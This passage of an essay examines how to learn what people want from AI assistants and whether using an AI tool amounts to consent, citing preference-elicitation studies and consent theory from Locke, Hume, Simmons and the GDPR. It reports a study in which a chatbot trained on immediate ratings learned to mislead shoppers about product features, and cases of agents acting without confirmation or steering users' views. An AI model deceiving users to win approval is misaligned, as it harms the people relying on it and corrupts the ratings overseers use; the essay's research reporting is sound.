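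Real consequences can take a long time to appear, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. In its main example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products whose details only the chatbot can see. After she decides whether to buy, a language model simulates what happens next. For example, she might learn whether the television has the 8K resolution she needed. She then rates the chatbot. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on these hindsight ratings and another on ratings given before the outcome. During training, a language model played the customers and raters.

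The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead. In one conversation, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. As training on immediate ratings went on, simulated customers became more satisfied while the value of what they bought fell.

Liang and colleagues then tested both versions with 200 real people. Each participant received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the service again and could return the product.

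| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between two chatbots, even though most buyers who used one of them wanted their money back.

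The method can also tolerate some errors in the simulation. The model that simulates the outcome doesn't need the chatbot's statements as input, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by lying about the product. Occasional simulation mistakes about televisions add errors to the ratings but don't reward deception.

This is good evidence that hindsight helps when whether the advice was good is a matter of fact. But the researchers assigned participants their requirements, so the study didn't test whether hindsight reveals what people want. The consequences of Ruth's drafts are also much harder to simulate, because they depend on her particular friends and may take months to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

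An app could instead wait a week and ask Ruth whether she is glad she sent the message. Many users would ignore the question, and Ruth might not know how her friend had felt. She might also regret a good message because it arrived just after terrible news. Such bad luck averages out over many ratings, but if friends are too polite to complain about drafts, more ratings won't reveal their dislike. Asking later also wouldn't protect someone like Bob, who sincerely approves of the conspiracy theories once a recommendation system has converted him.

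### Talking it through with a model

Hindsight ratings don't require people to explain themselves, and when people do explain what they want from AI, they tend to be brief. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions, averaging 40 words, that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some wanted the model to give unpopular views. The paper describes these answers as "top of mind" preferences, which an interviewer could have asked people to explain.

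Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used a language model as the interviewer. Their system builds a separate reward model for each person, in these steps:

1. The person sees a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explains whether each one shows a quality such as respect.
2. The language model suggests which features she seems to be judging by, and others she might consider.
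3. She says whether those features matter to her. If her view has changed, she can go back and judge the examples again.
4. The system shows her an example that it finds hard to classify, and she explains her judgement of that too.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new examples on her behalf.

In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched an agent collect apples in a small grid of orchards, some belonging to other agents, and judged whether it was respectful. Together they used 12 criteria. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven criteria each. The personal reward models matched their judgements of new examples 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective conversation and 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving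 car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the models matched their judgements 65% of the time with the conversation and 53% without it.

The conversations took about 16 minutes on average in the orchard study and 18 in the car study. They can be worth that time when people judge by very different standards. In the orchard study, an ordinary model trained on 30 of a person's own judgements reached only 59%, and one trained on everyone's judgements did no better than guessing. But in the car study, where people agreed more, the same kind of personal model reached 79% with 30 judgements, much better than the conversation did. This fits the finding that a few choices between lotteries predict later choices as well as a written prompt does.

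The accuracy figures also don't show whether the system discovered people's standards or supplied them. Participants judged the test examples after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If the system suggests that respect includes picking up rubbish, and someone adopts the idea, a reward model given the conversation will predict her judgements better than one without it. Researchers could check this by randomly varying the suggestions people get and asking everyone to judge the examples again a month later. If people's standards followed the suggestions they got, the conversation would be steering them.

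### Finding the values behind a choice

Interviews can also be used to elicit people's general values, rather than their verdicts on examples. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot ask people what they pay attention to when they make choices that matter to them. It discarded merely practical considerations. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but may value a place where they can talk intimately. The chatbot then summarised each value on a card.

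Next, participants compared pairs of cards for a particular situation and said which value was wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. Suppose one of Ruth's cards is about answering friends quickly and another about making a frightened friend feel less alone. She might decide that the second is wiser because it explains why speed mattered. An assistant guided by it could suggest that she send one line of her own now and write properly later. Many people's judgements are combined into a moral graph, a network showing which values people consider wiser than others in each situation.

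In a trial with 500 Americans on three divisive topics, including advice about abortion, 89.1% felt the process represented them well. As many thought the final graph was fair, even if other participants hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people as experts.

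Agreement across such a divide is encouraging, but feeling well represented isn't much evidence that a value is one's own. The chatbot writes a card about what someone cherishes, in better prose than most people would manage, and few people would object to such a card. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that these values are harder to fake than slogans, because only someone who lives by a value knows what to pay attention to. Their argument is plausible when the person supplies the details, but less so when the chatbot does.

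In the comparisons, people also judge which value is wiser. Ruth could agree that comforting a friend is wiser than answering quickly without wanting an assistant that held her to that every evening. Blair and colleagues' later method avoids this problem by keeping each person's standards separate, but it loses the chance to learn from people with more experience.

### Asking about one task at a time

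A company may only need to know which tasks people want to hand over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents, systems that can carry out whole tasks for a user. The 45 tasks covered nine areas of life, and each person considered one task from each area. Their main question was, if an AI could do the task completely, "how much of the task would you want it to do?"

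People rated how much they wanted the AI to do on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). The average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but only 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. About as many people chose none (16%) as the entire amount (15%). The share who wanted the AI to do everything was highest for communication, at 25%.

That doesn't clearly support Ruth's assistant, because communication covered five different tasks, and Ruth herself would give different answers for her dentist and her friends. Travel and communication were the areas people most wanted to delegate, but people would pay the least for these two and mental health, with medians of $5 to $6.50 for a single use. People may have wanted to delegate travel and communication tasks mainly because they are small.

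The survey asked whether people worried that handing over a task would make life less exciting or fulfilling, a concern that doesn't show up in usage data. People who worried more wanted slightly less automation, by about 0.08 points for each step on a five-point scale. Trust in the AI had a much stronger association, with people wanting 0.47 points more automation per step. These are associations, so they don't show that making an agent more trustworthy would lead people to delegate more.

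Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often wanted AI to do much of a task while a person stayed involved or kept the final say. The written answers give weaker support for the final say. About a quarter of participants asked for the AI both to act and to assist, but fewer than 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what it did. People may have assumed they could approve its actions, or not thought of it. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that people prefer agents that ask permission before acting, even if asking makes the agents slower. If people mention approval mainly when a question brings it up, a designer who used only open questions would underestimate how much they want it.

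Surveys like this are cheap, and they separate tasks that a single question about AI would lump together. But respondents were imagining agents that most had probably never used for these tasks. Nearly nine in ten considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. Respondents also answered only once. A company could do better by showing people logs of what they already delegate, as the oracle study did, and asking them again after a month of using the agent.

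### Deliberating in groups

Ruth can decide alone how to write to her friends, but other people have a say in whether her nephew's school should allow AI. For shared questions like that one, researchers can use a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. As Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) explain in *DeliberationBench*, organisers first poll a random sample of citizens. The participants then receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same poll again.

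The opinions of such groups can change considerably. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes and benefits, climate policy, voting rules and AI chatbots. Across 65 proposals, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points.

Some of the change in participants' views might have happened without the discussions, so organisers often survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes an October 2024 forum where nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should behave. A control group of 1,033 people only answered the two surveys. A year later, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated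 on proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions, and another 340 people were in control groups.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

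These conclusions resemble what people say in ordinary surveys, and neither summary gives figures for opinions before and after deliberation, so it's unclear what it added. The sponsors also had a stake in the result, since "yes, with safeguards" is a convenient answer for companies that sell agents. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, which reduces the risk of steering participants. But companies that want to know what people would accept may not ask whether people would rather do without agents.

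Deliberation also takes hours of each participant's time and requires access to experts. Simulation would need far fewer resources, but it has not worked well. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 AI agents from participants' original survey answers and had them debate in groups of six. The agents' opinions didn't match the real panel's at the start, and they didn't change in the same way. Debate didn't consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

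### Who speaks, who leads and who rationalises

Methods based on conversation favour people who are good at it. One participant in the study of self-driving cars decided several difficult cases by "vibes", and such a person may have firm preferences that an interview would miss. The interviewer can help people put their preferences into words, since Claude wrote better prompts from people's lottery choices than people wrote for themselves. Other methods need few words. Anyone can give a hindsight rating, and a company can learn something by varying the default without asking a question. But the most fluent members of a group discussion may still decide its outcome. Organisers could check whether less talkative participants feel differently about the outcome a few weeks later.

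AI interviewers may also steer people's views, even without being instructed to. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading language models, and most discussed policy proposals from the four deliberative polls. Of those who discussed the proposals, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Their opinions moved by an average of about one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

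The changes tended to go in the same direction as those in the deliberative polls, which suggests that talking with the models had some of the same effect as good information and discussion. A control group that chatted with the models about travel showed no such pattern. But unlike the polls, the conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. And even with a correlation across 65 proposals, a model could still mislead people about any one of them.

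The six models had very similar effects, so two chatbots may agree only because they share a bias. Asking a second model is therefore probably a weaker check for Ruth than starting again from the opposite position.

In a trial reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who had reflected with an AI's guidance before a group discussion were no more extreme or certain in their views afterwards than a control group. The differences were 0.01 and 0.04 points, well within what chance would produce. This offers some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out that the AI steered people's views, because an AI that moved everyone from mildly against a policy to mildly in favour would leave both measures unchanged.

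Reflection can also go wrong without an interviewer. If Ruth has to give reasons, "I want to be sincere" is easier to defend than "I was tired and the draft was fine", so she may change her preference to fit the more defensible reason. Thinking longer doesn't guarantee more consistent answers, either. In the kidney study, people who took longer over the repeated comparisons were somewhat less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult each comparison was.

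The best way to test whether reflection only produces respectable excuses is to see how people get on with what they decided. A company could ask users to think carefully about how much AI help they want with personal messages, then give a random half the settings they chose and leave the rest with their old ones. If reflection only produces excuses, the first half should be no more satisfied than the second after three months, and many of them should have turned AI drafting back on. People sometimes defend a decision because they remember making it, so the company should count how many switch back as well as ask how satisfied they are. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment came closest to such a test, but it followed people for minutes rather than months.

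| Method | Informed | Stable over time | Free of steering | Predicts later regret or satisfaction | Affordable at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings | Yes, where the consequences come to light | Unknown | Less reward for misleading people, but no protection if the AI changes their values | Yes for simple purchases, within minutes | Yes, if simulation is accurate enough |
| Reflective dialogue | Partly, through varied examples | Unknown | Doubtful, since suggestions changed some people's standards | Unknown; predicts judgements made the same day | Moderately, at 16 to 18 minutes a person |
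| Moral graph | Partly, through other people's experience | Unknown | Doubtful, since a chatbot writes the cards | Unknown; most people felt well represented | Moderately |
| Delegation survey | No, unless people have tried the agent | Unknown | Fairly good, though wording matters | Unknown | Yes |
| Deliberative poll | Yes, if the briefing is balanced | Unclear; control groups help to separate real change from drift | Depends on who sets the questions and briefing | Unknown | No, and simulated citizens are a poor substitute |

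## Adoption as consent

Even if a company used the best of these methods and knew for certain what Ruth would want on reflection, it wouldn't have her permission to go ahead.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, the philosopher A. John Simmons (1979) distinguishes two senses of "consent". One is an attitude of approval. The other is an act by which a person gives someone else a right to do what only she would normally be free to do, and takes on an obligation not to interfere. Only the act changes anyone's rights, and it does so whether or not she approves.

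In Simmons's account, consent must be voluntary and intentional. A person can consent insincerely, but not by accident. On this account, adoption can count as consent only if using a product, or leaving it switched on, can be an intentional act of permission. Political philosophers have long argued about a similar problem, because very few people have explicitly agreed to be governed.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

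John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that only a person's own consent can make him subject to a government. Since most people never give it explicitly, he allowed for tacit consent. In his view, anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory agrees to obey its laws, whether he owns land, takes a lodging for a week or is just "travelling freely on the highway". An AI company could similarly argue that by enjoying the drafts, Ruth accepts the terms that come with them.

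In Locke's version, the obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so someone who has consented only tacitly can leave and owe nothing more. Locke compares such a person to a guest who finds it convenient to stay with another family for a while. The guest must follow the rules of the house but doesn't become a permanent member of the family. By this reasoning, the company couldn't keep reading Ruth's messages after she stopped using the assistant.

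David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), raised two objections to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. First, a person can consent by staying only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice, and most people believe they owe allegiance from birth. Second, a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no free choice to leave. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would have to jump into the ocean and drown to get away. The man's presence on the ship doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority.

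Hume thought consent was the best foundation for government where it really existed. His example of the truest tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Someone who reads about several AI assistants and installs one is in much the same position. Ruth is partly like the sleeping passenger, because she did nothing to get the assistant, but she can get rid of it by changing a setting. Her case falls between Hume's two examples, and they don't settle it.

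### When silence counts

Simmons offers a more detailed test. At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Simmons thinks the members have consented just as much as if they had shouted "aye". Silence can have this meaning, in his view, when it meets five conditions:

1. The person knows that the situation calls for her consent.
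2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

The chairman would violate the fourth condition if he required members to do a back handspring to object, and the fifth if he had objectors dismissed and imprisoned. Lesser discouragements don't matter, so a member's silence still counts as consent if she keeps quiet because she is nervous or worries that the chairman won't give her a lift to the station.

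Because writing a letter takes effort, it's hard to infer from Ruth's tap that she prefers the draft. But that effort doesn't make the tap involuntary, so she can still give permission by tapping. The lift to the station doesn't make the board member's choice involuntary either. Joseph Tussman, who thought that living in a country could amount to consent, wrote that calling such a choice involuntary because the alternative is less pleasant is "to confuse convenience with necessity". Simmons replied that people who emigrate can lose their home, family and friends, which may be a disaster for them. People rarely lose that much by giving up a drafting assistant.

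### Three ways to acquire an AI tool

The conditions give different results depending on how a person came to use the tool.

| Condition | Feature switched on by an update | Tool an employer expects staff to use | Personal agent with access to accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that her consent is in question | Often not, since she may not notice the feature | Perhaps not, since she may take it as an instruction | Yes, when she connects an account |
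| Has time to object and knows how | Only if the app announces the change and shows the switch | Only if managers invite objections | Yes at first, but later only if the agent pauses |
| Knows when it will be too late | Rarely, since the feature is already running | Rarely | Not if the agent sends or buys things without warning |
| Can object easily | In some apps, while others have no switch | Depends on the workplace | Yes, though she can't recall a sent email |
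| Can object without ruinous consequences | Usually | Not if she could lose her job | Usually |

On the day of the update, Ruth's silence fails the first condition, because she doesn't know there is anything to consent to. Once she knows about the assistant and can find the switch, each press of send clearly authorises the app to send that message, but not to read everything her friends write to her or train a model on her replies. She may not even know that it does these things. To treat her silence as consent to them, the company would have to tell her what it planned, give her a date and put an easy way to refuse in front of her. It would be simpler to ask her and leave the assistant off until she answered.

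Employees may have too much to lose by refusing AI. Simmons says that silence doesn't count as consent if people can object only by resigning and losing their company benefits. Simmons (1998, *Forms and conditions*) also rules out consent extracted through an unfair bargaining advantage. The social media coordinator who used ChatGPT to keep up with 15 posts a day may have had no safe way to refuse. But employers don't need fresh consent for every tool. Someone who takes an office job agrees to follow reasonable instructions, which may include using a particular spreadsheet program. An employer may therefore be entitled to require an AI tool, but it can't cite the resulting use as proof that the staff agreed to it.

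The case for treating adoption as consent is strongest for personal agents. If Ruth installs one and connects her email, calendar and bank card, she knows she is giving it access, and nobody is forcing her. But it is less clear how far her permission extends. If she asks the agent to book a train, she hasn't obviously agreed to let it email her boss to say she will be late.

### Consent to a task and consent to each step

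*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) tested how people react when an agent does what they asked without checking with them first. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They had it find a payment deadline, write to a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

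Students wanted the agent to ask first more in the email task than in the others, with an average rating of 4.65 compared with 2.40 to 2.85. They also trusted it less, with a rating of 3.10 compared with at least 3.80. All 20 students identified the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task, even though the task was to have the agent draft and send the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message once it was written, but still wanted a safeguard, "because I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

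Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, which they define as dissatisfaction with an agent that went beyond what the user would have authorised, rather than one that made a mistake. That definition doesn't quite fit the student who had told the agent to send the email. It is more accurate to say that the student consented to the task but not to every step, since nobody can agree to the wording of an email they haven't seen. Similarly, a client can tell her lawyer to write to her landlord and still expect to read the letter before it goes.

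A confirmation step also lets users withdraw before it is too late. If an agent puts a file in the wrong folder, the user can object afterwards and lose very little, but objecting to an email is no use once the professor has read it. The students' ratings fit this explanation, since they were much less interested in having the agent ask before it searched a folder or recommended an internship. Eight of them were surprised to find that it had saved their schedule as a file without telling them, but in that case mentioning the file might have been enough.

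The study has some weaknesses. The email task also had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the discomfort may have come from the quality of the work, although most students considered the email adequate or good. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The students used only one agent, in a version that sent emails without showing them first, so they may have been reacting to that design. But they knew the email was going to a test account, and they might have objected more strongly if it had gone to a real professor.

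Few people in Wheeler and colleagues' survey explicitly asked to approve an imagined agent's actions. The contrast with these students suggests that some people discover they want a final say only after an agent has acted without giving them one. If so, a user's general "yes" when she sets up an agent is weak permission for steps that she can't undo and that other people will see. She can give stronger permission in advance by being specific, for example by letting the agent confirm dental appointments without asking.

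### Compliance without hope

The students thought it was worth objecting, but people who no longer believe that may comply with almost anything. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control the information companies have about them but feel unable to. They consider this resignation a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

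Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, extend the idea to AI, drawing on workshops with German school students aged 15 to 18 in 2024 and 2025. Many of the students were enthusiastic about AI, but they also felt dependent on digital services and doubted that they could influence the future. One said, "I think we're all just getting dumber". Another had always wanted to be an architect but was no longer sure, because they thought AI would probably soon do the job. Some feared that cutting back would leave them excluded.

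Siebold and colleagues argue that this resignation helps sustain itself. When people keep using systems they distrust, AI's spread looks inevitable, and companies can cite that inevitability to resist regulation. If this argument is right, it would be wrong to treat this use as consent, since people would be complying partly because others' compliance had convinced them they had no choice.

Their paper is mainly theoretical and doesn't count how many students felt this way. The workshops covered subjects such as data protection and stories about AI, which could have prompted gloomy thoughts. Some of the examples also have other explanations, such as students who set a limit on their screen time and then switched it off, who may have had trouble with self-control. The work is still good evidence that some young people feel they have no alternative to AI.

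A resigned person fails Hume's first test because she doesn't think the matter depends on her choice, and she fails it even if she is mistaken. Suppose Ruth has switched the assistant off twice and an update has restored it each time. The company then fixes the problem, but she doesn't try again. Her silence isn't consent, even though the switch would now work. The company is at fault for teaching her that refusal was useless. If she had got that idea from a newspaper column, the company would be less to blame, but it still wouldn't have her consent.

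Refusal can sometimes work. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) argues that many opt-outs offer a false choice. For example, someone can turn off location tracking in a social media app while a ride-hailing app still has it on. But Kane also points to people who hold phone-free gatherings and Californian drivers who are organising against self-driving cars. Meta also withdrew its Instagram image feature after three days of protest. A company that wanted real consent would have reason to publicise such cases.

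### The legal rule on silence

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it requires a clear affirmative act. Ticking a box or choosing a setting can be enough, but the law excludes "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity". The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. The law firm White & Case reports that the court held that websites can't obtain valid consent through a box that is already ticked.

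According to the European Data Protection Board's guidance, *Consent under GDPR* (2026), scrolling down a page doesn't count as consent, and "improving user experience" is too vague a purpose for anyone to consent to. A photo-editing app can't require users to accept location tracking that editing doesn't need. An imbalance of power, such as between employer and employee, can make consent invalid. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, so if a user can give an assistant access to their messages with one tap, the company can't hide the off switch five menus down.

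The law is stricter than Simmons, who would accept silence as consent if it met his five conditions. One good reason for the difference is that a chairman can see that everyone at the table is awake, while a company with millions of users can't tell which of them read the announcement. Under the GDPR, the company has to be able to demonstrate that they consented.

But the GDPR's rule that inaction isn't consent applies only when a company relies on consent to use personal data. A company may also use data that it needs to fulfil a contract, for instance, or to pursue legitimate interests that the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh. It might therefore be able to switch on an AI feature lawfully without anyone's consent.

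### Continued use and too many questions

Treating adoption as consent still has some merit. Davis (2017) defends Locke in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* by interpreting tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which contrary evidence can overturn. People rely on presumptions like this every day. If Ruth orders the same coffee every morning, the barista may start making it when she walks in, and she can always say "not today".

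In the same way, if Ruth has known about the drafts for a year and can easily switch them off, the company can reasonably presume she permits it to offer them. Her remark to her sister that she would rather write her own messages doesn't overturn this presumption, because it only expresses a preference and she has never told the company to stop. She may have good reason to want a better assistant, but she can't fairly complain that this one keeps offering drafts.

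The presumption is weaker when a mistake would be serious or hard to discover. Ruth will notice if she gets a coffee she didn't want, but she may never find out that a company has trained a model on her messages. The presumption also depends on her really being able to opt out. If her employer required the app, or if she had concluded that the switch didn't work, the company could infer very little from her continued use about what she permitted.

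Too many requests for consent can also lead people to agree automatically, a problem known as consent fatigue. As Kane notes, most internet users don't read the terms and conditions of new apps. If Ruth's agent asked for approval before each of 30 steps, she would probably be tapping "yes" without looking by the tenth. Simmons's standard requires her to know what she is agreeing to, so it is doubtful that such a tap would count as consent.

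European lawmakers are trying to reduce the number of consent requests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, these would bring fewer cookie banners, one-click answers and preferences saved in the browser. But in their June 2026 text, the member states' governments, acting through the Council, dropped the automated browser signal meant to replace the banners. The trade publication PPC Land reports that they did so after intense lobbying in which Google played a central role. Usercentrics, which sells consent-management software, says the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 but the Parliament has yet to adopt one, so the changes are not yet law.

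Consent fatigue is a good reason to ask fewer questions, but not to treat silence as consent. If 28 of the agent's 30 steps are searches, it could ask only about the other two, a payment and an email. Ruth could also give standing permission for small payments. Pochampally and colleagues similarly recommend separate rules for different kinds of action, but they warn that people may choose overly permissive settings if the rules become too complicated. An agent's makers would need to choose sensible defaults, and the cautious default for irreversible actions is to ask.

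### People who were never asked

Even when Ruth's consent is clear, it covers only what is hers to permit. Locke argued similarly that a father may bind himself by a promise but "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity". When Ruth lets an assistant read her incoming messages, the friend whose father is in hospital hasn't agreed to anything, and may not know that the assistant exists. An agent with access to an inbox reads messages from everyone who has written to the inbox's owner, including some who may have refused to use AI themselves.

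This doesn't mean Ruth needs permission from every friend. People often show each other messages, and she would do nothing wrong by asking her sister how to reply to this one. The GDPR also exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities, but that exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the assistant. The friend could reasonably expect Ruth to consult her sister without expecting a company to store the message and train a model on it. Using an assistant that ran entirely on Ruth's phone and kept no copy would be more like asking her sister.

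Parents are a partial exception. Under the GDPR, online services that rely on consent need a parent's authorisation for children under 16, although countries can set the age as low as 13. Ruth's sister can therefore consent to a chatbot's use of her son's data if he is young enough. She can't consent for his classmates, even though his use of AI may add to the pressure on them to keep up.

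## Which preference an AI system should follow

Ruth's permission allows an assistant to offer her drafts, but it doesn't settle whether a good assistant would keep offering them. Suppose she has spent a week without the assistant and asked her friends about the drafts, and it is now clear that her considered preference is to write to them herself. She still sends the assistant's drafts at breakfast. The app has a record of both her preference and what she does, and its makers have to decide which it should follow.

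Three other imaginary people make the problem harder in different ways. A driver follows a navigation app on every trip, though he has noticed that he no longer knows his own city and wishes he did. A student asks a chatbot for an essay the night before the deadline, though she chose the course to learn to write. A patient with a slow-growing tumour can have an operation or regular monitoring. He understands both options, has thought about them for weeks, and wants his doctor's AI to decide.

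An AI system could follow the person's choice, their considered preference, or norms that suit its role. It could also do as they ask while helping them notice that their choice conflicts with their considered preference.

| What the AI follows | Ruth | Driver | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Drafts the message | Gives every turn | Writes the essay | Decides |
| Considered preference | Leaves the box blank | Stays quiet on familiar roads | Coaches her | Decides, since he has thought it over |
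| Norms for the role | Drafts, within limits her friends could accept | Gives safe directions | Helps as far as the school allows | Recommends, and the doctor confirms |
| Instruction, with a reminder | Drafts, and mentions her wish to write | Gives directions, and sometimes suggests a drive without them | Offers coaching before writing | Asks what he most wants to avoid, then decides |

### Leaving people to choose

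Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's own choices, rather than an expert's opinion of what is good for them, should determine what they get. The usual defence, that people know their own lives best, is weak here because Ruth's choice goes against her own judgement.

Robert Sugden, one of the economists who criticised the idea of an inner rational agent, defends letting people choose even when their choices are unwise or inconsistent. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, so economists should recommend wider opportunities instead of trying to satisfy preferences. If Joe takes cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday for no good reason, nobody has to work out which he really prefers, as long as the cafeteria sells both. Sugden has in mind a person who treats her past and future choices as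 her own, including those she wouldn't make now.

On this view, a good messaging app offers Ruth a draft and a blank box, makes both easy to reach, and lets her choose. But an app that opens with the draft gives her the same two opportunities as one that opens with the blank box. A designer therefore can't use Sugden's criterion to decide which to build, though the order may well determine what she sends.

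People can also lose opportunities by using a product. If in five years the driver can't find his mother's house without the app, he will have lost an option that nobody took away from him. Anyone who cares about opportunity has a reason to mind that, even though the driver chose freely on every trip.

The argument for consumer sovereignty is weakest in the student's case, because her choice also harms other people. Her classmates compete with her for marks, and an employer may rely on a grade she didn't earn.

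### Acting on the considered preference

Ruth's considered preference probably rests on fewer mistakes, which is the case for following it. Until recently it was hard to act on such preferences for each person individually. In *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) point out that leaving people alone respects their choices but does little about their mistakes. A nudge, which steers people without removing any option, can address mistakes, but using one means assuming that the same behaviour is good for everyone. They think algorithms could instead help each person towards what she would choose with her most considered judgement and all the available information.

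Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, recommends that regulators start with a presumption in favour of people's choices about their own lives, provided those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. By that test, Ruth's decision after a week of reflection deserves more deference than her tap at breakfast. But regulators make general rules in public and have to defend them, whereas an assistant would apply the test privately to each of her taps.

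Suppose the assistant withholds the draft. Ruth writes three good lines of her own on a quiet morning, but when she is late for work, her friend at the hospital hears nothing until the evening. Ruth wasn't thinking of that kind of morning when she made up her mind, so her considered preference about messages in general may not be her considered preference about this one. The assistant could make an exception, but then it would be weighing her friend's need against her wish to be sincere, which Ruth would probably want to do herself.

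Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, raises two further difficulties. People may approve of a choice on reflection and regret it years later, and it is unclear which judgement should count. They also tend to value an outcome more, and regret it less, when they own the process that led to it. If the assistant hides the drafts because it predicts that Ruth would want this, she writes her own messages but has had no part in the decision to do so.

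If she told the app on Sunday to hide the drafts for her six closest friends, the decision would be hers, and the app would be following an instruction she could withdraw rather than a prediction. She could also decide in advance how easy it should be to change her mind on a tired Tuesday. Similarly, the driver could ask his app to stay silent on any road he has driven ten times. Following such instructions seems to be the best way for an AI system to act on a considered preference, though it only helps people who take the trouble to give them.

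### Paternalism

In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know people's "real" selves can ignore what people actually want and coerce them in the name of those selves. An AI developer could similarly misuse considered preferences to justify paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. If Ruth complains that the assistant has overruled her, the developer can answer that she would agree if she thought about it more, and no complaint could refute that. A company could also use this argument to claim that its users really want the premium subscription.

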